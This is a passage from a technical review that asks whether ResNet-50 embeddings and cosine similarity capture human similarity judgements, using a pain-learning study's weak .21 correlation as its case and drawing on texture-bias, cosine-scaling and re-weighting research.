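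Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers ignore this source of variation. They built pairs of models that performed equally well across 1,000 stimuli, then simulated experiments that used small random subsets of those stimuli. A good test should declare one model better in only 5% of such experiments. Tests that accounted for differences between participants, but not between stimuli, did so in up to 60%. The error rate grew with the number of participants, because more participants give a more precise estimate of how the models perform on the chosen stimuli, including any accidental advantage one model has on them.

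Their remedy is bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of stimuli at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and checking how much the result varies. In the simulations this kept false alarms below 1%, but it also made real effects somewhat harder to detect. Bootstrapping can't help the pain study much, because that study has only six objects. The gap between .83 and .21 is so large that chance selection of objects probably doesn't explain all of it, but the exact values are unlikely to carry over to another set.

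### How well could any model have done?

Ratings contain noise and people disagree, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation it could reach, called the noise ceiling. Nili and colleagues estimate this as a range. For the upper end, they average everyone's ranked matrices and correlate the result with each person's matrix. This is slightly too generous because the average includes that person's own data. For the lower end, they leave that person out of the average.

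The pain study has no noise ceiling because it compared the models with a single matrix of medians, though the individual ratings would allow one. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* correlated each model with each participant's judgements, then tested the correlations across participants. Nili and colleagues recommend at least 12 people for this kind of test, and the pain study has 25 with complete ratings. This approach could also show whether a few people rated by appearance.

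Noise in the ratings can't be the main reason for ResNet-50's low score. The category model reached .83 on the same medians, so they must contain a strong and consistent pattern. Noise could still lower the network's score somewhat, because its cosines also order the pairs within each category. If people's ratings had no reliable order within categories, even a network that separated the categories perfectly across all formats would score only about .75.

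Finally, people rated the pairs after a pain task in which category mattered, and a better statistic can't correct for that. If the task pushed them towards category, the .83 overstates how much people rely on category without such training.

The existing data allow a partial check. If learning made people rate by category, those with higher explicit-learning scores should show a larger gap between their same-category and different-category ratings. A clear relation would suggest that learning affected the ratings. Finding no relation would not rule out an effect of the session, because even people who never learned the link with heat had spent the whole session looking at animals and vehicles. Measuring that effect would require ratings from people who had not done the pain task.

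## What does a ResNet-50 embedding encode, and is it low-level?

The pain study describes its ResNet-50 cosines as measuring "low-level image features", which are local properties such as edges, colour and contrast. The first layers of ResNet-50 compute such features, but the last layers compute features that distinguish a thousand kinds of object. The label therefore fits only some of the network's layers, and the study does not name the layer it used.

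### One picture through the network

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50 as part of a family of networks with 18 to 152 layers. The pain study used a copy that differs from the original only in a detail of how the network shrinks its grids, according to the copy's description (Hugging Face, *ResNet-50 v1.5*).

ResNet-50 receives a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels across the picture, two pixels at a time, and produces 64 feature maps, or channels, of 112 × 112. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each small block, which reduces each map to 56 × 56.

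Four stages follow, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block contains three convolutions. The first combines the channels at each position into fewer channels, the second applies 3 × 3 filters to these, and the third increases the number of channels again. From one stage to the next, the grid halves in width and height and the number of channels doubles. The 50 layers in the name are the initial convolution, the 48 convolutions in the blocks and the final classifier.

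| Output of | Grid | Channels | Largest patch of the picture behind one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 × 7 pixels |
| First pooling step | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 × 11 |
| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 35 × 35 |
| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 91 × 91 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 267 × 267 |
| Stage 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 427 × 427 |

The last column follows from the filter sizes and the steps between filter positions in the Hugging Face version. A value at the end of stage 1 depends on at most a square 35 pixels wide, which might contain a dog's eye or part of a wheel. By the end of stage 3 the square is larger than the picture, so a value near the middle of the grid can depend on the whole picture.

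After stage 4, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 7 × 7 grid. This gives a list of 2,048 numbers with no record of position, so moving a dog from the left of the picture to the right changes the list little. The classifier then computes a score for each of 1,000 classes by multiplying the 2,048 numbers by that class's weights and adding the products. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

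### Residual connections

Kaiming He and colleagues found that an ordinary network with 34 layers had a higher error on its training pictures than one with 18. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input through unchanged, so the result suggested that the training procedure has difficulty finding weights that do this.

Their solution was to add each block's input to its output:

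y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to the block, F(x) is the result of its convolutions and y is the output passed to the next block. If the block should ideally leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F(x) towards zero. The block therefore learns a correction to its input, which is the "residual" in the network's name. Where the number of channels changes, the network first converts x to the right size with a small convolution.

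With these connections, the deeper network had an error of 25.03% on new pictures, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer version. Without them, the deeper network did slightly worse than the 18-layer version, with an error of 28.54% compared with 27.94%.

The additions also let simple features pass along the connections into later blocks, so an embedding taken from a late layer may still contain some low-level information alongside information about objects.

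### What the training rewards

Kaiming He and colleagues trained their networks on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, each with one of 1,000 labels, making up to about 120 passes through the collection. They cropped the photographs at random, flipped some and varied their colours, so the network had to produce the same label despite these changes.

Such a classifier is usually trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, which for each picture is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of .90 gives a loss of about 0.1, and .01 gives 4.6. After training, ResNet-50's most probable class was correct for about 77% of new photographs, and the correct class was among its top five for about 93%.

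The classifier can only multiply and add, so it can achieve good accuracy only if weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers distinguish the classes. The pooled output must therefore contain information about the kind of object, in a form that is easy to extract.

The second consequence is that training does not directly reward the network for grouping animals together. ImageNet has separate classes for tabby cats and Siamese cats, and the loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If it assigns a picture of a tabby a probability of .30 for "tabby cat", the loss is the same whether the remaining .70 goes to "Siamese cat" or to a kind of truck. Animals may still end up near each other in the embedding because they share visible features, but the category model's division into animals and vehicles is at most a by-product of training.

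### Which output did the pain study use?

The pain study refers only to "image embeddings", and its analysis code link goes to the laboratory's general GitHub account, not to a script for this comparison. The software offers several possible embeddings.

Hugging Face's *ResNet* documentation describes an output called pooler_output, which is the last layer's values averaged over the grid. The classifier is a linear layer on top of it. For this model, pooler_output is the 2,048 numbers described above. A Hugging Face example loads the same model and prints the size of the last grid before averaging, 2,048 channels of 7 × 7. Someone could also flatten that grid into a list of 100,352 numbers. Cosines between such lists would depend on where in the picture each feature appears, so they would be lower for two similar dogs in different positions.

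The software can also return the output of each earlier stage. Its documentation uses "embeddings" for the output of the initial convolution and pooling step, which has only 64 channels. Elsewhere, "image embedding" usually means the pooled output of the last stage, so a researcher who followed the documentation's usage would get low-level features instead.

The pooled output seems the most likely choice because it is the only one of these that gives a single list of numbers per picture without further processing. A forum user in *Correct way to get ResNet features from a pre-trained model?* planned to use ResNet-50's pooled output this way. But the pain researchers chose ResNet-50 for its resemblance to early and middle stages of human vision, which would be a reason to take an earlier layer. Only they can confirm which layer they used, by sharing the code or stating it in the methods.

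The meaning of the .21 correlation depends on which layer the cosines came from. If they came from an early layer, a weak correlation is unsurprising and shows mainly that people did not rate the pairs by edges and patches of colour. If they came from the pooled output, the embedding contained object information by design, and "low-level" is the wrong description. The weak correlation would then need a different explanation, such as how the network handles drawings and words, or how cosine similarity uses the 2,048 numbers.

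### What each depth can contain

The patch sizes in the table limit what an early layer can represent. Each value at the end of stage 1 depends on too small a patch to encode the outline of a dog that fills the picture. Averaging an early layer's values across the whole picture doesn't help much, because the average reflects how often small patterns occur but not how they fit together.

The evidence on what the layers contain is mixed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reviews two accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects. In the first, early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels and windows, and late layers combine the parts into objects. Visualisations of late features support this account because they often highlight object parts.

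In the second account, an object's surface pattern, such as fur or scales, matters more than its overall shape. Networks still classify pictures well after researchers scramble the global shape but keep the texture. In another study that Geirhos and colleagues cite, a linear classifier that used only a network's texture statistics performed almost as well as the original network.

They also tested BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 in which each value depends on only a small patch of the image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the correct class was among the top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. Patches of 33 × 33 pixels raised this to 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the standard network.

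A 33 × 33 patch is slightly smaller than the patch behind a stage 1 value in ResNet-50, so small patches contain a lot of information about which object a picture shows. Stage 1 may not make this information easy to extract, because it applies only a few layers to each patch, while a BagNet applies all of its layers. However, the AlexNet results described earlier suggest that early layers make some of it available, since category already made a difference from the second layer onwards.

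Even an early layer contains some category information if animals tend to share fur and vehicles tend to share metal and glass. Cosines from an early layer would merit the label "low-level", but they would not measure similarity in appearance independently of category.

### Texture against shape

To find out which account describes the networks better, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combine the shape from one picture with the texture from another. They started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They used a method called style transfer to combine these into 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only original pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so a wrong answer to a combined image could not come from failing to recognise one of its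 sources.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of the 16 categories. The instructions told them there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture. The networks classified the same images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score for this test:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

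The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. If a network gave 11 shape answers, 39 texture answers and 50 others to 100 images, its shape bias would be 11/(11 + 39), or 22%.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

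For the cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", and no cat was among its top three classes.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph takes its texture from a random painting, so texture no longer predicts the class. This network's shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the one trained on standard ImageNet. The two networks had the same architecture, so the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. The pain study's justification for using ResNet-50 was what its architecture has been shown to simulate, but two networks with that architecture can disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or an elephant. The copy on Hugging Face was trained on standard ImageNet photographs, so it probably shares the preference for texture.

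The cue-conflict test forces a choice between shape and texture, so a network that gave texture only slightly more weight in every picture would choose texture every time and score 0% for shape, even though it used both almost equally. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided this problem by suppressing shape, texture or colour separately and measuring how much performance fell. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. Some cue-conflict images are also flawed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows examples in which the supposed texture contains recognisable shapes. Geirhos and colleagues themselves used textures made of many repeated objects, such as rows of bottles.

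The two conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Texture and local shape are both small-scale features, and neither includes the arrangement of head, body and legs that makes an outline look like a dog. This gives the pain study's "low-level" label some support, even if the cosines came from the last layer. The pooled output identifies objects, which low-level features don't, but it may do so largely from small details. However, testing the classifier's answers can't fully settle what the embedding contains, because the classifier may give little weight to shape information in the 2,048 numbers, and cosine similarity weights those numbers differently.

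How well fur-like or metal-like detail survives in a cartoon is a separate matter, which depends on experiments with drawings.

Burgert and colleagues report that modern training methods and newer designs can greatly reduce the reliance on local shape. These designs include ConvNeXt, an updated convolutional network, and vision transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other from the first layers. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still found that standard image networks mostly followed texture in a cue-conflict test, while networks trained with guidance from language moved towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that networks moved close to the human range after learning from edge-based data, but describes this only as a change of preference because of Burgert and colleagues' objection. A recent network is therefore not automatically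 a better measure of shape, and anyone choosing one needs to check how it was trained.

### What cosine similarity does with the 2,048 numbers

Each block in ResNet-50 ends by replacing negative values with zero. In another widely used version of the network, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, each block does this after adding its input, and the last block does it just before the final averaging. The averaging therefore produces 2,048 numbers that are all zero or more, so the lowest possible cosine between two pooled embeddings is 0 rather than −1.

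Anything that all pictures have in common raises every score further. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, at right angles to the shared part. Two pictures whose individual parts are unrelated then have a cosine of .90. Even if the individual parts point in opposite directions, the cosine is .80, so all scores fall between .80 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1.

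In this simple case the order of the pairs stays the same, so a rank correlation with people's ratings would not change. In more complicated cases the shared part changes the order. Each invented embedding below has two numbers. The first is high for animal-like detail and the second for vehicle-like detail, and the drawings have less extreme values than the photographs.

| Picture | Embedding | Cosine with the dog cartoon | Embedding minus the mean | New cosine with the dog cartoon |
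|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a dog | (5, 3) | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Photograph of a dog | (8, 0) | .86 | (4, −4) | 1 |
| Drawing of a car | (3, 5) | .88 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Photograph of a car | (0, 8) | .51 | (−4, 4) | −1 |

The mean of the four embeddings is (4, 4). Before it is subtracted, the cartoon dog is closer to the drawn car (.88) than to the photographed dog (.86). Afterwards, the cartoon dog is closer to the photographed dog, with a similarity of 1. The original embeddings already contained all the information about category, but their cosine similarity depended more on both drawings being near the average.

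Subtracting the mean can also be a mistake, because it makes the cartoon dog and the photographed dog identical in direction, which hides a real difference in how they look. The mean also depends on which pictures are included. In the pain study, a third of the new cues were written words, and including them would shift the mean subtracted from the drawings and photographs. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) recommends deciding what counts as similar before choosing how to normalise the data.

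Cosine similarity also gives more influence to dimensions with large values. If the values in one dimension are ten times as large as those in another, the product of two images' values in that dimension is a hundred times as large, and these products are added up in the top half of the formula. A handful of the 2,048 numbers could therefore determine most of the score. The classifier doesn't have this problem, because it can give a small weight to a dimension with large values. Researchers can similarly use human judgements to learn how much each dimension should count, which is called re-weighting.

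### Does the cosine depend on accidents of training?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised a more basic objection. They studied matrix factorization, a simple model for recommending items to users. It gives each user and each item a list of numbers, and predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

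Suppose three films have the lists P = (1, 2), Q = (2, 1) and R = (0, 1), and a viewer has the list (3, 3). The predicted scores are 9, 9 and 3. P has a cosine of .80 with Q and .89 with R, so R looks more similar to P. Multiplying the first number of every film by 10 and dividing the first number of every viewer by 10 changes the films to (10, 2), (20, 1) and (0, 1), and the viewer to (0.3, 3). The predictions are still 9, 9 and 3, but P now has a cosine of .99 with Q and only .20 with R. The two versions of the model make identical predictions for every viewer, even though the film closest to P changes from R to Q.

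Whether training can produce either version depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values. Steck and colleagues compared two kinds. The first penalises only the combined predictions and acts like dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training. It leaves the scale of each dimension free, so the cosines are arbitrary. One valid choice of scale makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. The second penalises the two sets of lists separately, much as weight decay penalises large weights in deep networks. It gives a single set of cosines, but the penalty determines them, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of meaning.

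They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, so that they knew which items belonged together. Different choices of scale produced very different patterns of cosine similarity from the same data.

Their proofs apply only to linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because such networks combine several kinds of regularization in different layers.

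Channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 can be rescaled, though. One can multiply a channel by 10 throughout that stage and divide by 10 every weight that later applies to it, including the classifier's. Replacing negative values with zero doesn't interfere, because multiplying by 10 doesn't change a value's sign. The network then assigns each picture the same probabilities as before, but the cosines between its embeddings change.

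Training is more likely to produce some of these versions than others. He and colleagues used weight decay and no dropout, which is closer to the second of Steck and colleagues' cases than to the first. So the scale of each channel in the finished network is probably not random, but it reflects a penalty on the weights and the path that training took, neither of which has anything to do with how people judge similarity.

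Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training rather than the cosine. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, the scale is no longer arbitrary, and cosine similarity ranks pairs in the same order as ordinary distance. Networks such as CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, are trained this way. Normalising after training does not help, because the arbitrary scales are already part of the embedding. Bouhsine concedes that the problem is real for deep networks that use batch normalisation (a step that rescales each channel during training) and weight decay. ResNet-50 uses both, and its standard training objective contains no cosine, so by this argument the defence doesn't cover the measure in the pain study.

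Evidence from language models complicates Bouhsine's rule. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text models and seven datasets. In ten models, the variation between texts was spread over many dimensions, and no other measure beat cosine by a useful amount. In the other nine, a few dimensions dominated, and a measure that ranks the numbers within each embedding and compares the ranks agreed with the correct answers better than cosine did, by about .05 in Spearman's rho. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's performance.

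Models trained with a cosine objective usually had variance spread across many dimensions. E5-Mistral was an exception, with a few dominant dimensions despite this training, and other similarity measures outperformed cosine on it. Cosine worked as well as any other measure on multilingual BERT, which had no such training. So the spread of variance in the finished embedding seems to be a better guide to whether cosine will work well than the training objective is. One can check this spread by calculating the share of total variance in the largest single dimension.

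Cosine similarity can also be systematically wrong. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine underestimates how similar people judge common words to be, and traced this to how often the words appear in the training data. An image network could have a comparable problem with objects that are common or rare in ImageNet, though a result from text doesn't establish that.

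ResNet-50's cosines are still meaningful, since they picked out the matched barns and lighthouses in the memory study described earlier, which arbitrary numbers would be unlikely to do. But those images were all scenes of a similar kind, so large differences in format could not dominate the scores. If image embeddings behave like text embeddings, Parupudi's average gain of .05 suggests that a better formula alone would not close a gap as large as the one between .21 and .83.

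The pain study's 24 images would be enough to check whether its conclusion depends on the choice of layer and formula. One could recalculate the 108 cosines from the first pooling step and each of the four stages, with and without subtracting the mean, and compare each set with the ratings. If every version gave a correlation near .21, the choice would matter little. If the correlation rose sharply in the last stage or after subtracting the mean, the original figure would mostly reflect how the researchers extracted and compared the embeddings.

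## How well do such embeddings predict similarity between photographs?

ResNet-50 was trained on photographs, so photographs are the fairest test of its embedding. In several large studies, networks of this kind predicted human similarity judgements of photographs moderately well. Their raw similarity scores clearly correlate with those judgements, but don't capture much of what people agree on. Researchers can recover some of the missing information from the embedding by changing how much weight each dimension gets.

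### Ratings of 720 photographs

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, collected six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set called "various". More than 1,200 online participants rated pairs within each set from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Each of the 7,140 possible pairs in a set received ten ratings.

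The researchers ran the photographs through four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and a ResNet. They took each embedding from the last layer before the classifier, which in the ResNet is the pooled list of 2,048 numbers. After standardising each dimension, they multiplied each pair's embeddings entry by entry and added the products, as in the numerator of the cosine formula. Using ordinary distance instead gave almost the same results.

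VGG predicted the ratings best. The share of variance its raw embedding explained ranged from 19% for furniture to 58% for animals. The mixed set is the closest to the pain study because it includes objects of different kinds. VGG explained 37% of the variance in that set, a correlation of about .61. A correlation of .21 corresponds to only about 4%.

The paper tabulates these scores only for VGG. The four classifiers performed similarly after the researchers adjusted the embeddings, but the ResNet's raw scores may not have been as good as VGG's.

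VGG's raw embedding also lacked structure that was obvious in the ratings. Tree diagrams drawn from the ratings grouped the animals into sensible families, but those drawn from the raw embedding did not. Grouping the animals by raw similarity put primates with four-legged animals, and small land animals with sea creatures.

### Giving each dimension a weight

Peterson and colleagues then gave each dimension its own weight:

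sᵢⱼ = w₁fᵢ₁fⱼ₁ + w₂fᵢ₂fⱼ₂ + …

Here sᵢⱼ is the predicted similarity of photographs i and j, fᵢ₁ is the first number in the embedding of photograph i, and w₁ is the weight of the first dimension. The raw score is the case where every weight is 1.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for animal-like detail, vehicle-like detail and grass. A dog on a lawn is (2, 0, 3), a horse in a stable is (2, 0, 0) and a tractor in a field is (0, 2, 3). The raw score is 4 for the dog and the horse but 9 for the dog and the tractor, because of the grass. If people pay little attention to the background, the third dimension should have a low weight. With the same embeddings and weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, the dog and the horse still score 4, but the dog and the tractor score only 0.9.

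Regression finds the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to people's ratings. VGG's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so there are 4,096 weights to adjust and only 7,140 ratings to fit. With so many weights, the regression can fit accidental patterns in the ratings as well as real ones, so a close fit is weak evidence that the weights would predict new ratings well.

Peterson and colleagues guarded against this by penalising large weights and using cross-validation. They divided the pairs into six parts, learned the weights from five and predicted the ratings in the sixth. They repeated this for each part, so every pair's rating was predicted with weights learned from other pairs.

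Each photograph occurs in 119 pairs, so for each photograph in a test pair, the program will usually have learned from about 99 other pairs containing it. The program could pick up something peculiar to that photograph, such as people finding it unlike all the others. To rule this out, the researchers ran a stricter test in which no photograph appeared in both the training and the test pairs. The table gives the share of variance explained for both tests.

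| Photographs | Raw embedding | Re-weighted, new pairs | Re-weighted, new photographs | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | .58 | .84 | .74 | .90 |
| Automobiles | .51 | .79 | .58 | .83 |
| Fruits | .27 | .53 | .36 | .57 |
| Furniture | .19 | .67 | .35 | .65 |
| Vegetables | .27 | .52 | .35 | .62 |
| Various | .37 | .72 | .54 | .70 |

On average across the six sets, re-weighting raises the variance explained from .37 to .68 for new pairs, but only to .49 for new photographs. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore depends on having seen the same photographs in training, though the remaining improvement appears in all six sets.

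*Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* describes a related method called pruning, which removes some dimensions and leaves the others unchanged. This is equivalent to giving each dimension a weight of 0 or 1.

### Does re-weighting just fit the answer to the data?

Adjusting the weights predicts people's ratings well only if the embedding contains relevant information. When Peterson and colleagues shuffled the embedding data and repeated the whole procedure, the variance explained never exceeded .01. The test on new photographs also addresses the simplest concern, that thousands of weights could just fit the ratings they were adjusted to match.

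The weights worked much less well for other kinds of object. Weights learned from animals explained 11% of the variance for fruits and 2% for furniture. The best transfer was from the mixed set to animals, at 41%, compared with 58% for the raw embedding. In every combination, weights from another set did worse than no re-weighting.

This makes sense because a dimension that distinguishes animals from vehicles has much the same value for every animal, so the program could learn little from ratings of animal pairs about how much weight to give it. To predict judgements across categories, the program needs to learn its weights from pairs that cross categories.

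When the researchers learned one set of weights from all six image sets, the variance explained rose from 30% to 60%. They also report that weights from any five sets predicted the sixth well, with values from .53 to .63, but these values are hard to accept as they stand. The value for fruits (.63) is higher than both the value for weights learned from the fruit ratings themselves (.53) and the agreement between people (.57). Animals have the lowest value, although they were the easiest set in every other test. The pattern would make more sense if each value described the five sets used for training instead of the one left out.

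A second experiment provides better evidence that the weights reflect similarities that people perceive. The researchers applied the weights to 120 new photographs of each kind, which nobody had rated, and had a program sort these into groups using either the raw or the re-weighted similarities. New participants, learning by trial and error, found the groups based on re-weighted similarities easier to learn.

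### More flexible transformations

Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) point out in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* that using one weight per dimension is restrictive. A classifier uses only weighted sums of the embedding, so rotating all the embeddings and the classifier's weights in the same way leaves its answers unchanged. The individual dimensions therefore needn't correspond to anything people notice. If the difference between two dimensions separates sparrows from warblers, weighting each dimension separately can't isolate that difference.

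Attarian and colleagues used a full table of weights, in which every dimension of one picture's embedding can combine with every dimension of the other's. For VGG-16 this means 16.8 million weights instead of 4,096. They tested it on photographs of 16 bird species. Participants saw one bird and chose which of two others was more like it, so guessing would be right half the time.

VGG-16's raw embedding predicted 67.8% of the choices. Peterson and colleagues' method predicted 78.0%, and the most flexible version of the new method predicted 90.3%. These figures are for new choices about birds that had already appeared in other choices given to the program. Accuracy was lower for new photographs, but the methods ranked in the same order.

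The best version also allowed similarity to depend on direction, so that bird A could be more like bird B than B is like A. This matches an old finding in psychology that people may judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea, because they think of different features depending on which country comes first. Cosine similarity can't represent this because it is the same in both directions.

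### Choosing the odd one out

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) used a much broader test than birds: THINGS, which has photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants in an earlier project had seen three photographs at a time and chosen the one least like the other two. The choice is easy with a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree when the three are a knife, a table and a candelabra.

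The researchers calculated the cosine between the embeddings for each of the three pairs of photographs. They treated the pair with the highest cosine as the most similar and the remaining photograph as the odd one out. Guessing would match a person's choice 33.3% of the time, and the noise ceiling, the best that any model could do, is about 67.2%.

The table shows some of the networks tested. The last column gives each network's score after a linear transformation learned from people's choices about other objects.

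| Network | Raw cosine | After transformation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, two standard ImageNet versions | 49.4% and 51.0% | 53.7% and 56.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained with squared error | 41.0% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained with a cosine objective | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on jigsaw puzzles instead of labels | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-50 version of CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 52.8% | 59.9% |
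| ViT-G/14, trained on about three billion labelled pictures | 53.9% | 61.2% |

A standard ResNet-50 scores about halfway between guessing and the best possible result. Its embedding probably does slightly worse, because the researchers reported the better of two layers for networks trained on labels. With the standard objective, the classifier's scores consistently did better than the layer below, from which embeddings are usually taken.

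The ResNet-50 versions show that the training objective made a large difference. Network size made almost no difference, with an 18-layer ResNet scoring 51.1% and a comparable 152-layer one 51.0%. Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs were hardly any better at predicting people's choices (a correlation of .10 across all the networks). Larger and more varied training data helped mainly after the transformation, when the networks trained on captions or on billions of pictures did better than the others.

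The networks' accuracy also varied by subject. Networks trained on ImageNet did worst when the choice depended on a property related to animals. When it depended on vehicles, ResNets trained with a cosine objective did best and the caption-trained networks were among the worst. Even where people almost all agreed on the odd one out, ImageNet networks got 10% to 30% of the answers wrong, so human disagreement doesn't explain all of their errors.

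### Present in the embedding but missed by cosine

The linear transformation helps distinguish between two reasons for a low score. The embedding may lack the information that people use, or it may contain that information in dimensions that have too little weight in the cosine similarity. A fixed transformation can't add information about a photograph, so if it improves predictions for new objects, the embedding already contained the information needed for that improvement.

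SigLIP, another network trained on pictures and captions, is a clear example. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) learned a linear transformation of its embedding from the THINGS choices, without changing the network. They tested it on 118 photographs that other people had arranged on a screen by similarity. SigLIP's rank correlation with these arrangements rose from .28 to .74 with the transformation, so judging the embedding by the first correlation alone would badly underestimate what it contains.

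The same procedure doesn't always improve a weak raw correlation this much. For a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, it raised the correlation from .06 to only .23. Either that model's embedding lacks much of the information people use to judge similarity, or a linear transformation can't extract it. The standard ResNet-50 is in between, since the transformation improved its odd-one-out score by about five points but left it more than ten points below the best possible score.

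The transformation learns from people which information in the embedding to count, as re-weighting generally does, so held-out tests answer only half of the objection. They show that the embedding contains the information, but the raw cosine remains a poor measure for anyone who doesn't have human judgements to learn from.

### Broad categories are the weak point

The split between animals and vehicles is much broader than ImageNet's labels. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people to test similarity at different levels. They included an ordinary ResNet-50 in one of their comparisons.

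| The three photographs | ResNet-50 | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Two from one category, one from another | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| All from the same category | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| From three different categories | 46.5% | 61.9% |

ResNet-50 is excellent at the first task, which closely resembles what it was trained to do. Its score can exceed the agreement between people because the researchers compared it with the majority's choice, and single participants often differ from the majority. It does much worse on the third task, where all three photographs come from different categories and the question is which two have more in common, such as deciding that a dog belongs with a horse and not with a truck. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six newer vision models and also found that they generally matched people less well on broad similarity than on fine visual similarity.

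Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues then tried to correct this by training. They used the transformed version of a larger SigLIP network to pick the odd one out in ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce its choices. On the sets with three different categories, these networks' scores rose from 35–57% to 66–69%. This training changes the networks themselves, so unlike re-weighting, it doesn't show that the information was in the original embeddings.

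They also tested their networks on Peterson and colleagues' mixed set. Before the new training, the networks' rank correlations with people's ratings ranged from .09 to .48, and the three vision transformers trained to classify ImageNet scored .09, .12 and .25. All the networks scored between .66 and .71 after the training. So a correlation of .21 would not be unusual for a raw embedding, even if every picture were a photograph.

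That comparison did not include ResNet-50. On the Levels choices across three categories, ResNet-50 did about as well as SigLIP's standard version (46.9%), which reached a correlation of .39 on the mixed set. If the two also performed alike on the mixed set, ResNet-50's correlation for photographs of varied objects would be well above the pain study's .21. This is a rough guess, because the networks ranked differently on the two tests.

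### Shepard's law and the effect of averaging

A more recent study seems far more favourable to such embeddings. Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025), in *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, tested 26 models, including ResNets, on Peterson and colleagues' ratings. Under Shepard's law, generalization from one thing to another weakens with the distance between them in "psychological space", steeply at first and then more gradually. One curve of this shape is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance. At distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 it equals 1, .37, .14 and .05, so it falls more over the first step than over all the later ones together.

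Nobody can observe psychological space directly, so researchers usually reconstruct it from similarity ratings. Carstensen and colleagues asked whether the distance between two embeddings (based on their cosine) could replace distance in that space. For nearly all the models, curves fitted the relation between embedding distance and rated similarity better than straight lines. The best type of curve explained 86% of the variance on average, and the models' distances explained 87% of the variance in distances reconstructed from the ratings. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel explained only 8%.

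These percentages are much higher than the 19% to 58% that Peterson and colleagues found for VGG's raw embedding on the same ratings. Most of the difference probably comes from averaging. Carstensen and colleagues divided the pairs into 100 groups and fitted the curves to the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual pairs, which is hard for a network to predict.

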